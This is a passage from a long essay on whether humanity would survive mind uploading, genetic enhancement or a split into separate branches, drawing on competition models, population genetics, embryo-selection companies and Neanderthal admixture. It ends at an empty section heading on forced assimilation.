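But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than countries that didn't, and with economies doubling every few weeks, it might fall too far behind to catch up within a year. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a single decision-making authority with no rivals, could succeed. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a lasting alliance, or perhaps even a moral code that everyone enforced.

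Hanson agrees that strong global coordination could prevent the spread of cheap copies, but he thinks the surveillance it needs would be hard to manage. Shulman suggests that superorganisms might supply that surveillance. Rival powers could send joint teams of inspectors into each other's territory and regularly reset them to an earlier saved state, so that they could neither change loyalties nor take secrets home. But an authority able to watch every computer could also make itself permanent. Carlsmith compares stopping dangerous rivals before they mature with the Greek god Cronus eating his children, though he still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this kind of control. If he is right, a law that preserved human traits would need to restrain its enforcers as well as the uploads.

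### Whether human traits would pay for themselves

The traits we value might survive competition because they are useful. In a December 2025 talk, *When does competition lead to recognisable values?*, Beren Millidge points out that harsh competition produced human beings. Groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. Millidge also doubts that competition makes all competitors alike. Plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single type has taken over, because when one type becomes common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses.

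Millidge says this depends on the circumstances, since cooperation is most beneficial when nobody is strong enough to defeat everyone else. Firm rules such as "never steal" are useful partly because we can't calculate the consequences of every theft. AIs or uploads with enough computing power might work out each time whether cheating was worthwhile, and if they could read each other's minds, they might not need trust at all. They might also merge instead of cooperating.

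Several people who commented on the talk made a sharper objection. One wrote that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only companies would be dead. Another distinguished real friendship from friendliness for gain, which lasts only as long as the gain. This seems right. Competition might preserve behaviour that looks like friendship without preserving the feeling, unless the feeling is the easiest way to produce the behaviour. In humans it probably was, because we have to decide quickly and find it hard to fake affection for decades.

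Competition would threaten some human traits much more than others. According to Lantz, Hanson thinks our values will mostly persist where they serve a purpose, but "spandrels", by-products of evolution that serve no purpose, may not. It is hard to tell which traits are spandrels. Curiosity probably helps a researcher, but a love of music might be a by-product or might help a team bond.

### Hanson on cultural drift

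Hanson's recent writing treats selection as part of the solution to harmful cultural drift. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that human cultures used to face constant selection. Those with harmful customs lost wars, starved or had too few children, and others replaced them. Now that the world is rich and peaceful and its cultures are increasingly alike, harmful changes in norms can go uncorrected. He sees falling birth rates as one result and expects a shrinking population to nearly halt innovation, after progress equivalent to a bit more than 50 years at past rates.

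Digital minds could solve the population problem and perhaps cultural drift. If people let digital minds multiply freely, the minds' wages would fall to subsistence and bad customs would again be fatal. Hanson is less sure that they would vary enough for selection to work, since easy communication might give them all one culture. He also worries that humans would control them too tightly for separate cultures to form, which he considers a neglected downside of AI safety.

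Overcoming Bias' *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* is somewhat more hopeful, because people who dislike leaving human life to the market may be willing to leave AIs to it. People could still prevent this by loving AIs enough to protect them from competition, or by fearing them too much. *The End of Culture*, on the same blog, favours replacing accidental selection with deliberate steering.

Bostrom also wants steering, but to protect worthwhile lives even where they are less competitive. Hanson wants cultures that can survive and grow, and he accepts, in Overcoming Bias' *Earth a Status Report*, that evolution will change his descendants' values "as needed". Hanson has a point that a culture which dies out protects nothing. But once a culture can survive, we have no reason to prefer another just because it would grow faster. A plague that killed all mammals would be fitter than they were,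 as Bostrom remarks, but its victory would not be good.

### Transformed or replaced

In one scenario, Mass Upload goes well and eight billion uploads return to their jobs, where they begin to compete. Copies of 1,000 people take over nearly all the work, and after thousands of rounds of competition, nobody plays, loves or wonders about anything.

Selection can change a population without changing anyone in it. If copies of a hard-working woman crowd out copies of a lazy man, the average person works harder, but neither of the two has changed. The rise of the 1,000 clans would therefore replace most people with copies of a few rather than transform them, even though humanity as a whole might continue. Ordinary descent replaces people less completely because it mixes families. Someone who lived many thousands of years ago and has any descendants today is probably an ancestor of everyone. Copies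 don't mix, so when the last copy of a person stops running, no descendant carries on part of them.

Competing uploads might also change themselves. Bostrom notes that people who expect to lose a competition may give up their pleasures before anyone forces them to. An upload who cut out music one year and friendship the next, and remembered both, would have been transformed, though not really by free choice. A real population would probably lose traits both because uploads changed themselves and because competitors replaced them, so the final result alone wouldn't show how much of the change was transformation.

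People who think humanity requires living bodies would say it ended with the scans, before the copies began to compete. Others define humanity by its abilities and aims, and would say it ends when the important ones disappear. On Toby Ord's account, that would be when no remaining mind could respond to moral reasons. Bostrom's broader definition might count even the unfeeling modules as humanity.

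This case is hardest for people who care about an unbroken history, because every module would trace back to a human brain through a continuous series of copies and edits. They could still say that humanity ended when minds stopped passing on projects and passed on only the means of making more copies. A reductionist would not expect to find an exact round of copying at which that happened, but whether anyone was still conscious would remain a question of fact.

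Humanity could also survive being outnumbered. After 1,000 rounds in the table there are still 48 million players, about the population of Spain. If they owned their hardware and the workers respected that ownership, humanity could continue among them for as long as they liked. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, even though humanity had survived, because the workers would have used up resources that could have supported far more good lives.

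Even if the last mind that still played disappeared, the loss might not be permanent. Hanson expects uploads to archive copies of themselves often, and an archived copy doesn't have to compete for work. Someone could run the copies again thousands of years later, if the storage had lasted and at least one of the workers still saw a reason to.

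## What would happen to people who decline enhancement

The last uploads who still played could survive only while the others respected their property, and people who refused to upload would depend on the same restraint. Merger, Mass Upload and Edited Descent all include everyone, which is probably their least realistic feature. Some people would refuse on principle, and many others could not afford it. If one person in a hundred stayed as they are now, humanity would have two branches, one of them with about 80 million people.

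### How one humanity could become two

In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the biologist Lee Silver imagined a market in genes splitting humanity. Extracts published by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against such technologies, describe a society a few hundred years from now in which the "GenRich", the 10% of Americans who carry synthetic genes, control the economy and the media, while "Naturals" work as labourers or in low-paid services. By the year 3000, according to Times Higher Education's *It's not the meek who will inherit*, the two classes are separate species, with as much romantic interest in each other as people now have in chimpanzees. Silver's scenario assumed that genetic technology would keep advancing at its rate at the time, but he thought the market would make its use inevitable.

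The split would happen in three steps, and the first is unequal access. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* notes that if genetic enhancement began today, it would reach only the few people who can get advanced fertility treatment. Prices might fall, as they did for phones, but a family that waited twenty years for a cheaper edit would already have raised a child without it.

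Next, people would choose partners within their own group. Many already marry someone they met while studying, and enhanced people might go to the same few universities. They might also worry that a child they had with an unenhanced partner would inherit only half of the enhancements their own parents had paid for.

In the last step, the designs would become incompatible. Suppose engineers put a package of new genes on an extra pair of chromosomes. The child of a mixed couple would inherit one copy instead of two, and might be infertile, like a mule, which has 63 chromosomes because a horse has 64 and a donkey 62. But Przewalski's horses have 66, and their foals with domestic horses are fertile, so engineers could perhaps avoid the problem. A company might choose not to, because infertility would stop its customers' children from passing on patented genes for free.

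The simplest outcome is a split into two branches, people who accept enhancement and people who decline it. J. N. Nielsen, writing for the website Centauri Dreams, instead expects history to branch repeatedly as technology removes old limits and groups make different choices.

### How much mixing holds two populations together

Populations that never mix become genetically different by chance, as some versions of a gene become common in one place and rare in another. Geneticists measure this difference with F_ST, which is the variance in a version's frequency between populations, divided by p(1 − p), where p is its average frequency. F_ST is 0 if the version is equally common everywhere, and 1 if every population has either only that version or none of it.

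In 1931 the geneticist Sewall Wright worked out how far migration limits this drift. Let N be the number of people who breed in each population and m the fraction who arrive from elsewhere in each generation, so that Nm is the number of migrants. Chance closes about 1/(2N) of the gap between F_ST and 1 in each generation, while migrants reduce F_ST by about 2m of its value. The two effects balance when (1 − F_ST)/(2N) = 2m × F_ST, which gives:

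F_ST ≈ 1/(1 + 4Nm)

| Migrants | Expected F_ST |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One every ten generations | 0.71 |
| One every two generations | 0.33 |
| One per generation | 0.20 |
| Ten per generation | 0.02 |

A single migrant per generation is enough to hold F_ST near 0.2, however large the populations are. One newcomer changes a population of ten million very little, but chance also changes a population that large very slowly. Wright remarked on how little interchange seemed necessary, in a passage quoted in *Migration and inbreeding*. Mills and Allendorf (1996), in *La regla de un-migrante-por-generacion en conservacion y manejo*, treat one migrant as a minimum for wild populations and recommend up to ten, because real animals rarely fit the model's assumptions. According to *Intergenic DNA sequences from the human X chromosome*, populations that split from a common ancestor can keep diverging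 slowly even with 3.3 migrants per generation.

Chance alone would barely make large human populations diverge genetically. *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration* (Whitlock and McCauley, 1999) gives a formula for how long F_ST, a measure of genetic difference between populations, takes to get halfway to its final value. With a million breeding people in each population and one migrant per generation, that takes about 277,000 generations, or 8 million years. Over the 500 generations of Edited Descent, two populations of that size would reach an F_ST of only about 0.00025 by chance, even if they never mixed.

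Editing is a much greater threat, and mixing offers little protection against it. Wright's model assumes that no version of a gene has an advantage, but clinics would choose versions deliberately. Suppose one in a hundred parents on the enhanced side comes from an unenhanced family. In a population of a million, that is 10,000 migrants per generation, enough to keep the two groups almost identical in unedited genes, such as those for blood type. But if clinics edited all the migrants' children, every enhanced child would still have the edits, and the groups would differ completely in the edited genes.

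Migrants also count only if they have fertile children. If the designs are incompatible and every mixed couple's children are sterile, Nm is zero no matter how many couples marry. The formula does not apply to uploads because they have no genes to exchange. They could still be friends with biological people, and perhaps marry them, but no children would connect the two populations.

While the two groups can still interbreed, edits can also spread from enhanced families to unenhanced ones. A parent with one copy of an edited gene passes it to half of their children, so marriage might bring enhancement to families who could never have afforded it, and to families who had refused it.

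### Embryo selection and editing in 2026

Parents can already choose between embryos by their genes, though no company yet sells anything that could create a new species. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes the process. A clinic makes several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and a laboratory reads the DNA in cells from each one. Software then combines the effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, which estimates the child's chance of having a disease or trait. Orchid Health calculates only health risks. Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics adds predictions for eye colour, acne and left-handedness.

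Embryo scoring can cost $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. The companies say they have scored thousands of embryos and helped produce dozens, possibly hundreds, of children. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics considers the scores too unreliable for choosing embryos, which the companies dispute. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* estimates that selecting with Herasight's IQ predictor adds 6 to 9 IQ points. A gain of that size might help a child at school but would not make them posthuman. Selection only chooses among combinations of the parents' genes, so children born this way can later have children with people who weren't selected.

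Embryo testing could still widen social divisions. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) quote Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the company Genomic Prediction, who expects parents to be interested in a test that triples a child's chance of getting into MIT. MIT has a limited number of places, so as more parents bought the test, applicants without it would be less likely to get in. If every applicant's parents bought it, no applicant would gain an advantage.

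Editing could go further, because it can add variants that neither parent has. The startups Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive had considered using edited embryos in pregnancies (Undark, 2026). Bootstrap Bio hopes to prevent inherited disease or enhance desirable traits, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). Manhattan closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin Genomics, whose launch statement mentions only severe inherited diseases. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that in September Origin was testing its method on cells.

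US regulations prohibit editing embryos that could become babies, though NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought the Trump administration might change this. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie hopes to get around the federal ban through state "Right to Try" laws. Legislators wrote those laws to give seriously ill patients access to unapproved treatments, so the laws may not cover embryos.

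In the European countries that have ratified the 1997 Oviedo Convention, Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to change the genomes of descendants. *Germline engineering and human rights* points out that this rules out heritable edits even to prevent a fatal disease. Article 13 does not cover embryo selection, which does not alter genes. Britain has not signed the convention, but its own law forbids clinics to implant embryos with altered nuclear DNA.

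### Slavery, war and small habitats

Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, wanted a worldwide ban before humanity could begin to split into separate species. Their draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species would require countries to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one whose inheritable genes had been deliberately changed. No country could opt out of individual articles. They argue that human rights depend on our belonging to one species. They think posthumans would probably see ordinary people as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary people might kill the posthumans first. They therefore call species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction, and think only a body representing everyone on Earth should be able to allow them.

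History gives more reason to fear that enhanced people would oppress those who decline enhancement than to expect a treaty against heritable genetic changes to prevent it. Slave owners belonged to the same species as the people they enslaved, and often had children with them, but this did not protect the enslaved. The danger seems to come from unequal power, which implants or uploads could produce without changing any genes. The treaty would also stop parents from repairing a single gene that would otherwise kill their child. Annas and colleagues cite Gregory Stock's objection that nobody could enforce such a treaty, because each country could profit by leaving it and capturing the market.

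People who decline enhancement could lose out even if nobody is hostile to them. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk says that when *Homo sapiens* became much cleverer than the other primates, it pushed them into small corners of the world, and that this is "one possible outcome for us". He was comparing gorillas with all of humanity in a world of superior AI, and he proposed a symbiosis with AI as the remedy. But if most people accepted that remedy, those who declined it would be in the gorillas' position. Farmers who cleared the forests mostly wanted land and had nothing against gorillas. Mountain gorillas have since recovered to just over 1,000 because people decided to protect them, which is encouraging, but their survival still depends on people wanting them to survive.

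### Whether posthumans would have a higher moral status

We usually justify treating gorillas worse than people by saying that people have a higher moral status, which gives them stronger claims against being harmed. Nicholas Agar feared that posthumans might use the same argument to justify treating us worse than themselves.

Allen Buchanan thinks enhanced people would not have a higher moral status than people who decline enhancement. On his view, anyone who can act on reasons and hold others to account has the full moral status of a person, and being better at these things does not raise that status. Similarly, a sixty-year-old's vote counts no more than a twenty-year-old's.

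The philosopher Jeff McMahan has explored why a single threshold for moral status is hard to defend. If our greater mental capacities give us a higher moral status than dogs, it is unclear why still greater capacities could not give someone a higher status than ours. Defenders of a single threshold have to explain why it lies just below most human beings and why there isn't another one further up. They also have to explain what protects newborn babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities, who can't hold anyone to account.

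The philosopher Thomas Douglas also finds Buchanan's answer inadequate. Most people think it is wrong to kill one person to save five, but acceptable to kill one mouse to save five people. If posthumans were as far above us as we are above mice, killing one of us to save five of them might be acceptable too. Douglas instead replies that posthumans would have stronger protection from harm, so the distribution of protection across all beings need not get worse. Unenhanced people could still have less protection than before.

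Buchanan's view fits how we treat each other, since we don't think a brilliant surgeon may sacrifice an average patient to save another brilliant surgeon. But such examples only cover differences within the present human range. The practical danger exists whether or not Buchanan is right, because posthumans who wrongly believed they had a higher status might treat us just as badly.

### Whether humanity should make way for posthumans

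Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, examines the more extreme idea that humanity ought to disappear for the sake of its successors. It builds on Julian Savulescu's claim that people who are going to have a child should choose the child with the best prospects:

1. Parents should have whichever of their possible children can expect the best life.
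2. Humanity is going to have descendants, so it has the same duty on a larger scale.
3. Posthuman lives could be much better than human ones.
4. So humanity should direct enhancement towards creating posthumans.
5. If we are impartial between species, and posthumans would have far more well-being than people, we should let posthumans replace us.

Rueda calls the fourth step the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, and thinks that a strict utilitarian who accepted it could regard human extinction as a duty. He rejects the principle for three reasons. First, many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably live side by side, with new inequalities and perhaps violence. Second, the project would be unfair, because people now alive and laboratory animals would bear the burdens for the sake of posthumans who might never exist, for example if a nuclear war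 ended the project halfway. Third, we don't know what posthumans would value, just as a chimpanzee wouldn't know how to plan a good life for a human, and posthumans might even want to go extinct to make way for something better.

Someone who expects a billion years of posthuman bliss could reply that it outweighs the costs in the first two objections. The third is harder to answer because it casts doubt on the bliss itself. The argument also has a gap that Rueda does not pursue. Parents who choose one embryo over another decide who will exist, but posthumans can exist without humanity ending. Only someone who wanted every resource to go to the best possible lives would object to leaving some for people who had declined enhancement.

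### Whether people could really decline

Enhancement could spread without anyone forbidding unenhanced children. D. Scott Phoenix expects people to give in to brain implants as they did to smartphones, and genetic enhancements might spread in the same way. How much people lose by declining depends on the enhancement. Extra height helps at basketball trials only if the other players don't have it, so each family that buys it makes things worse for those who don't. Resistance to measles helps protect even people who decline it, since neighbours who can't catch the disease can't pass it on. Higher intelligence would have both effects, because enhanced people might cure the cancers of those who decline but also take their jobs.

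The law can reduce the pressure a little. A 2008 US law forbids most employers to use genetic information in hiring, but they can still choose the applicant who learns the job in a day instead of a month.

In Edited Descent, parents decide for a child, who lives with the result. After a few generations, most unenhanced people would be unenhanced because an ancestor had refused or could not pay. Declining would be a real choice for them only if they could live decently without enhancement and could still change their minds, for themselves or at least for their own children. An adult could still get an implant, but nobody can yet redo the development of a brain.

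### Property, territory and political rights

Governments that wanted to protect people who declined enhancement could start with property rights. Robin Hanson expects biological humans who lose their jobs to uploads to live on their investments, partly because the uploads would rely on the same property laws. People who owned nothing would need a pension that grew with the economy. If output doubled every 15 years, a fixed pension would fall to about a thousandth of its original share of output after 150 years, and richer neighbours could outbid pensioners for land.

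Reserved territory would let people who decline enhancement keep a whole way of life. India forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, where a small population has long refused contact with outsiders. This has worked partly because nobody needs much from the island. Outsiders might not leave a reserve alone if it had valuable minerals or was a good site for computers. Isolation would also end mixing between enhanced and unenhanced people. Children born in a reserve should be free to leave, since otherwise the reserve would be much like the cages Musk described.

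Political rights could protect both the pensions and the land, but an equal vote gives a small minority little protection, and even less if uploads can copy themselves before an election. New Zealand has reserved seats in parliament for Māori since 1867, though other members can outvote the people who hold them. A veto over any change to their land, income or legal status would give unenhanced people more security, but someone would have to enforce it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people have power because others need them, a group that produced nothing anyone wanted could not enforce a veto by itself.

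All these protections therefore depend on the goodwill of people who could take them away. But enhanced people might also have a selfish reason to maintain them, because anyone who buys this decade's enhancements will fall behind the people who buy the next decade's. A rule that let the most enhanced people take what they liked from everyone else would eventually threaten almost everybody. This reason would disappear if one group got so far ahead that it never expected to be overtaken, so unenhanced people would do best to secure their rights before that happens.

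### Both branches, one or neither

If a species is a group whose members can interbreed, unenhanced people would still be *Homo sapiens*, but enhanced people who could no longer interbreed with them would not. Under Willi Hennig's definition, a species ends when its lineage splits, so *Homo sapiens* would end at the split even though the unenhanced branch hadn't changed. Oderberg would count both branches as human, provided the enhanced were still living, rational animals.

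People who define humanity by its abilities and aims would also say that humanity continued in both branches, unless one had lost something essential, such as its moral sense. People who care about an unbroken history might agree, as long as each branch kept passing down what it had received. By David Roden's criterion, only the unenhanced would still be human if the enhanced no longer needed them. A reductionist would ask what each branch had kept, and might find the unenhanced closer to us in their bodies and the enhanced closer in their science.

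A small remnant might not be enough even for people who want only *Homo sapiens* to last. A population with N breeding members loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variation each generation. With 50 breeding members, it would lose about 1% per generation and 99% over 500 generations. With 5,000, it would lose about 5% over the same period. Culture probably needs many more people than genes do. Iceland supports universities, novelists and a symphony orchestra with fewer than 400,000 people, but it can import medicines and machines. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's comparison with a forest also applies here, because a few trees behind a fence do not make up a forest.

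A larger remnant could also remind the enhanced what they had given up, and it would be insurance if their changes went badly wrong. But even a thriving remnant would not save the people outside it. If uploading turned out to kill people, a Mass Upload that left 10,000 islanders alive would be no better for everyone else than a nuclear war that spared the same 10,000.

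## What Neanderthal absorption and cultural assimilation show

Small groups have lived beside a larger and growing population before. The last Neanderthals lived in scattered bands in Europe while *Homo sapiens* spread around them. By about 40,000 years ago the Neanderthals had disappeared, though most people alive today have Neanderthal ancestors. More recently, many peoples have lost their languages and customs to powerful neighbours while their descendants lived on. Unlike the five test cases, these events happened, but there are few such precedents and we know about them mostly from the successors.

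### How earlier humans became us

Most palaeontologists trace our ancestry to an African population of *Homo erectus*, a species that appeared about two million years ago and had a brain roughly two-thirds the size of ours. The oldest fossils that many of them call *Homo sapiens* come from Morocco and are about 300,000 years old. Nobody in between would have noticed one species ending and another beginning. Walter asks in *The Human Race Will Come To An End. What’s Next?* whether the first Neanderthal knew that he or she was no longer *Homo heidelbergensis*, an earlier species. Presumably he or she did not, since a child so much like its parents would have had no reason to wonder.

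This change was at least partly anagenesis, which makes it the best precedent for Edited Descent. Some *Homo erectus* in Africa were our ancestors, but the population on Java died out about 110,000 years ago, apparently without leaving descendants.

Our own species also came from more than one population. The geneticist David Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, cites a model in which two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and came together again around 300,000 years ago, with everyone alive today getting about 80% of their ancestry from one and 20% from the other. If the model is right, mixing was part of how we became human long before anyone met a Neanderthal.

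Most of us are glad that *Homo erectus* became us, but that doesn't show that we need not worry about becoming something else. As Joe Carlsmith pointed out, nearly any successors would be glad of the change that produced them. He proposed a better test, which is whether the predecessors would approve on reflection, but we can't apply it to *Homo erectus*, who probably couldn't have understood the question. Our approval is also a biased sample, because only the branch that led to us is here to give it.

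Our descent from *Homo erectus* still shows that a lineage can change greatly without ending in misery, because we know from experience that our lives can be good. We may also have kept some of what *Homo erectus* cared about. A skull found at Dmanisi in Georgia belonged to an early human who lived about 1.8 million years ago and survived for years with only one tooth, perhaps because others helped with food. But as far as we know, nobody at Dmanisi had scientific work to finish or an opinion about whether their kind should last. We have both, so we could lose things that they never had.

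### What Neanderthals left in living people

Admixture is interbreeding between separated populations, which leaves ancestry from one in the other. Geneticists detect it by comparing living people's DNA with DNA from Neanderthal bones. In *50,000 years of Evolutionary History of India*, Kerdoncuff, Skov and colleagues (2024) found that Neanderthal ancestry averages about 1.5% in India, 1.3% in Europe and 1.8% in East Asia. Other methods give somewhat higher figures, often around 2%. African people average about 0.5%, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Modern Indian People Have a Wide Range of Neanderthal DNA, Study Finds*.

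Different people carry different pieces of Neanderthal DNA, so humanity as a whole has kept far more of it than any one person has. Kerdoncuff and colleagues searched each genome for stretches with many variants that are missing from a comparison group of 490 sub-Saharan Africans, then checked which stretches matched Neanderthal DNA. The pieces found worldwide cover 1,679 million letters of DNA, a little over half of the roughly three billion in a genome. They found 1,524 million of these letters in India alone, from fewer than 2,700 people. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *Deep history from the genomes of India*, suggests that the mixing happened near India, perhaps in what is now Iran or Pakistan.

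Two papers published in December 2024 date the interbreeding from the length of the pieces of Neanderthal DNA. A child with one Neanderthal parent inherits whole Neanderthal chromosomes. In each generation after that, chromosomes swap sections, so the Neanderthal pieces get shorter. After 160 generations they are on average about half as long as after 80.

*Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) studied the DNA of people who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia. Their segments of Neanderthal DNA were still long, which put the mixing only 56 to 98 generations before they lived. At 29 years per generation, that is about 1,600 to 2,800 years. Adding this to the radiocarbon date of one of the Ranis men places the mixing 45,000 to 49,000 years ago.

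Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues compared 59 ancient genomes with 275 from people alive today in *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (*Science*, 2024). They concluded that nearly all surviving Neanderthal ancestry comes from one long period of contact, between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. The two estimates agree well, though the studies share some authors and depend on similar assumptions about generation length.

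Natural selection influenced which Neanderthal DNA survived. Iasi and colleagues found that most of this selection happened within about 100 generations. According to the Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (2024), some of the variants that became common affect immunity, skin colour and metabolism. Other large regions of our genome contain almost no Neanderthal DNA, and one of them includes FOXP2, a gene involved in language. Nobody knows whether FOXP2 is the reason that region has so little, but even if much of a group's DNA survives, the traits people care about most won't necessarily survive with it.

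### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) sorts explanations for the disappearance into four groups, which can overlap. Modern humans may have outcompeted Neanderthals for food and territory through better hunting, a broader diet or larger social networks. Neanderthal populations may have been so small that inbreeding, low fertility or bad luck wiped them out. Climate change or new diseases may have killed them. Or modern humans may have absorbed them by having children with them.

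If competition or bad luck ended the Neanderthals, modern humans replaced them. Absorption would be closer to transformation, because Neanderthal families would have carried on and gradually become ours.

Modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without being better at anything. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) models two equally capable populations in which groups die out at random. In the model, modern humans keep arriving from Africa but no new Neanderthals arrive, so the Neanderthals eventually disappear. This weakens the argument that their disappearance proves we deserved to succeed them.

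Newcomers can also absorb a population without having any reproductive advantage. Suppose that 1% of the parents in each generation of a Neanderthal population come from outside, and that everyone has the same number of children on average. After n generations, 0.99ⁿ of the original ancestry is left, the same formula as for traits that fade by 1% per generation in Edited Descent. The table assumes 29 years per generation.

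| Generations | Years | Original ancestry left with 0.1% newcomers | With 1% newcomers | With 2% newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,450 | 95% | 61% | 36% |
| 100 | 2,900 | 90% | 37% | 13% |
| 200 | 5,800 | 82% | 13% | 1.8% |
| 400 | 11,600 | 67% | 1.8% | 0.03% |

If newcomers make up 1% of a population in each generation, about 2% of the original ancestry is left after 400 generations (0.99^400), even without any killing or much change in any one generation.

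In a more detailed version by Amadei and colleagues, Neanderthals live in small tribes, and a few modern humans join each tribe every 50, 100 or 150 years. If newcomers replace a fraction χ of the tribe each time, the Neanderthal share after j arrivals is (1 − χ)^j. For 99% of people to have only the modern human version of a given gene within 10,000 to 30,000 years, χ has to be between 0.8% and 8%. For example, an influx of 5% every century would take about 10,300 years.

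That may be too slow. By some estimates, the two populations overlapped in Europe for only 5,000 to 6,000 years. At the same rate, that would leave 5 to 8% of the original ancestry. Amadei and colleagues assume a longer period of contact, partly because modern humans reached the Middle East much earlier.

DNA from the last Neanderthals is a bigger problem for the model. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) found no long pieces of modern human DNA in Neanderthals from Belgium and France, some of whom lived after modern humans had reached the region. Geneticists now have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and none had a recent modern human ancestor. By contrast, all 13 modern humans from Eurasia with sequenced genomes older than 40,000 years had Neanderthal ancestry, and four of them had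 a Neanderthal ancestor only 4 to 10 generations back.

Amadei and colleagues anticipate this kind of evidence and reply that by then most tribes would already have become genetically modern, and the people we still recognise as Neanderthals would have come from the few isolated groups that had not mixed. At 1% per generation, however, a tribe would take about 3,200 years to go from three-quarters Neanderthal to one-quarter. If that happened across Europe, someone should eventually find a skeleton with roughly equal ancestry from both, but none of these 29 people comes close. The sample is small and covers few places, so absorption may have been common elsewhere. Hawks, in *Tracing the wave of Neanderthal-modern interactions*, thinks mixing eventually extended from Afghanistan to France.

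Bossoms Mesa and colleagues also found that harmful mutations had not built up in the late Neanderthals, which counts against slow genetic decline as the main cause. The evidence therefore favours replacement in northwestern Europe, though it doesn't show whether competition, climate or bad luck was responsible. Children of mixed couples may have grown up among modern humans, which would explain why the Neanderthal groups show no trace of them.

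### Why dilution does not explain today's 2%

The 2% in the table is similar to the share of Neanderthal ancestry in people today only by coincidence. The table shows a Neanderthal population as modern humans join it, whereas living people descend mostly from modern humans, who took in a smaller number of Neanderthals.

Their Neanderthal share was therefore never close to 100%. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026) reports that it may have been 6 to 10% just after the mixing, and that natural selection then removed much of it within 10 to 20 generations. After that it changed little, though in Europe it fell from about 2.4% in hunter-gatherers to 2.1% in early farmers, because the farmers arrived with less Neanderthal ancestry. *Limits of long-term selection against Neandertal introgression* reports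 no significant overall decline in Europe over the past 45,000 years.

Had Neanderthal ancestry been steadily diluted by 1% per generation for 45,000 years, even a population that started out wholly Neanderthal would have only about one part in six million of it left. Dilution stops when the newcomers have the same ancestry as everyone else, and outside Africa that happened long ago.

### Whether surviving genes make a surviving people

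More than half of the Neanderthal genome survives, and billions of people descend from Neanderthals. Even so, it would be odd to say that the Neanderthals survived, just as a few hundred Cornish words in English would not mean that Cornish had survived. No community has lived as Neanderthals did in the past 40,000 years, and if they had songs or stories, nobody knows them. The surviving DNA also comes from many different Neanderthals, and the people who carry it did not grow up as Neanderthals.

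The people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň are the opposite case. They were *Homo sapiens*, and Sümer and colleagues estimate that their population numbered only a few hundred. They included a mother and her young daughter, and the woman from Zlatý kůň, 230 kilometres away, was a distant relative. As far as anyone can tell, this population has no living descendants, so we descend from some Neanderthals but not from these members of our own species. It would have been little comfort to the last of them that *Homo sapiens* survived elsewhere, although anyone who cares only about the species can count that as the survival of their kind.

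A way of life can also last while most of a population's genes change. Reich proposes that a population related to modern humans spread into Europe between 400,000 and 250,000 years ago with a new way of making stone tools. The newcomers were outnumbered at the edge of the expansion, and local people kept joining them. In his computer simulations, local ancestry usually exceeds half within a hundred generations, and only a small fraction of the newcomers' genes remains at the end. The descendants of this mixed population would be the Neanderthals, with about 95% local ancestry and the newcomers' way of making tools.

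This is still a hypothesis, and Reich has to add an assumption about natural selection to match the DNA that children inherit only from their mothers. But if he is right, the Neanderthals had already been through a change in which genes and culture came from different peoples. A reductionist could accept that they were mostly the old Europeans by ancestry and the newcomers by their tools, without looking for a further fact about which people had really survived.

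### Peoples who changed their language

In recorded history, we can trace what happened to cultures as well as genes. The Old Prussians lived on the south-eastern coast of the Baltic and spoke a language related to Lithuanian. The Teutonic Knights, a German crusading order, conquered them in the thirteenth century. Settlers followed, and the last speakers of Old Prussian died in the early 1700s. The Old Prussians' descendants must number in the millions, but they are Germans, Poles and Lithuanians. The name "Prussian" passed to other people, and Frederick the Great's Prussians mostly spoke German. Likewise, if people in a thousand years still call themselves human, that won't by itself show that humanity has survived.

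Losing a language need not end a people, though. About half the population of Ireland spoke Irish in 1800, but less than a quarter did in the 1851 census. The famine had killed or driven out many speakers, and English was the language of courts, good jobs and emigration, so many parents wanted their children to learn it. The Irish still remained a people, and in 1922 most of the country became a self-governing state whose citizens mostly spoke English.

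It is hard to say how freely those parents chose the change. They decided what to speak at home, but British rule had made English valuable. Norwegian farmers who settled in Minnesota had a freer choice, and most of their grandchildren spoke only English. Their choice also did little harm to Norwegian culture, because millions of people in Norway carried it on. A people with no other homeland could disappear through the free choices of all its members, without anyone being wronged.

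### Forced assimilation and cultural genocide

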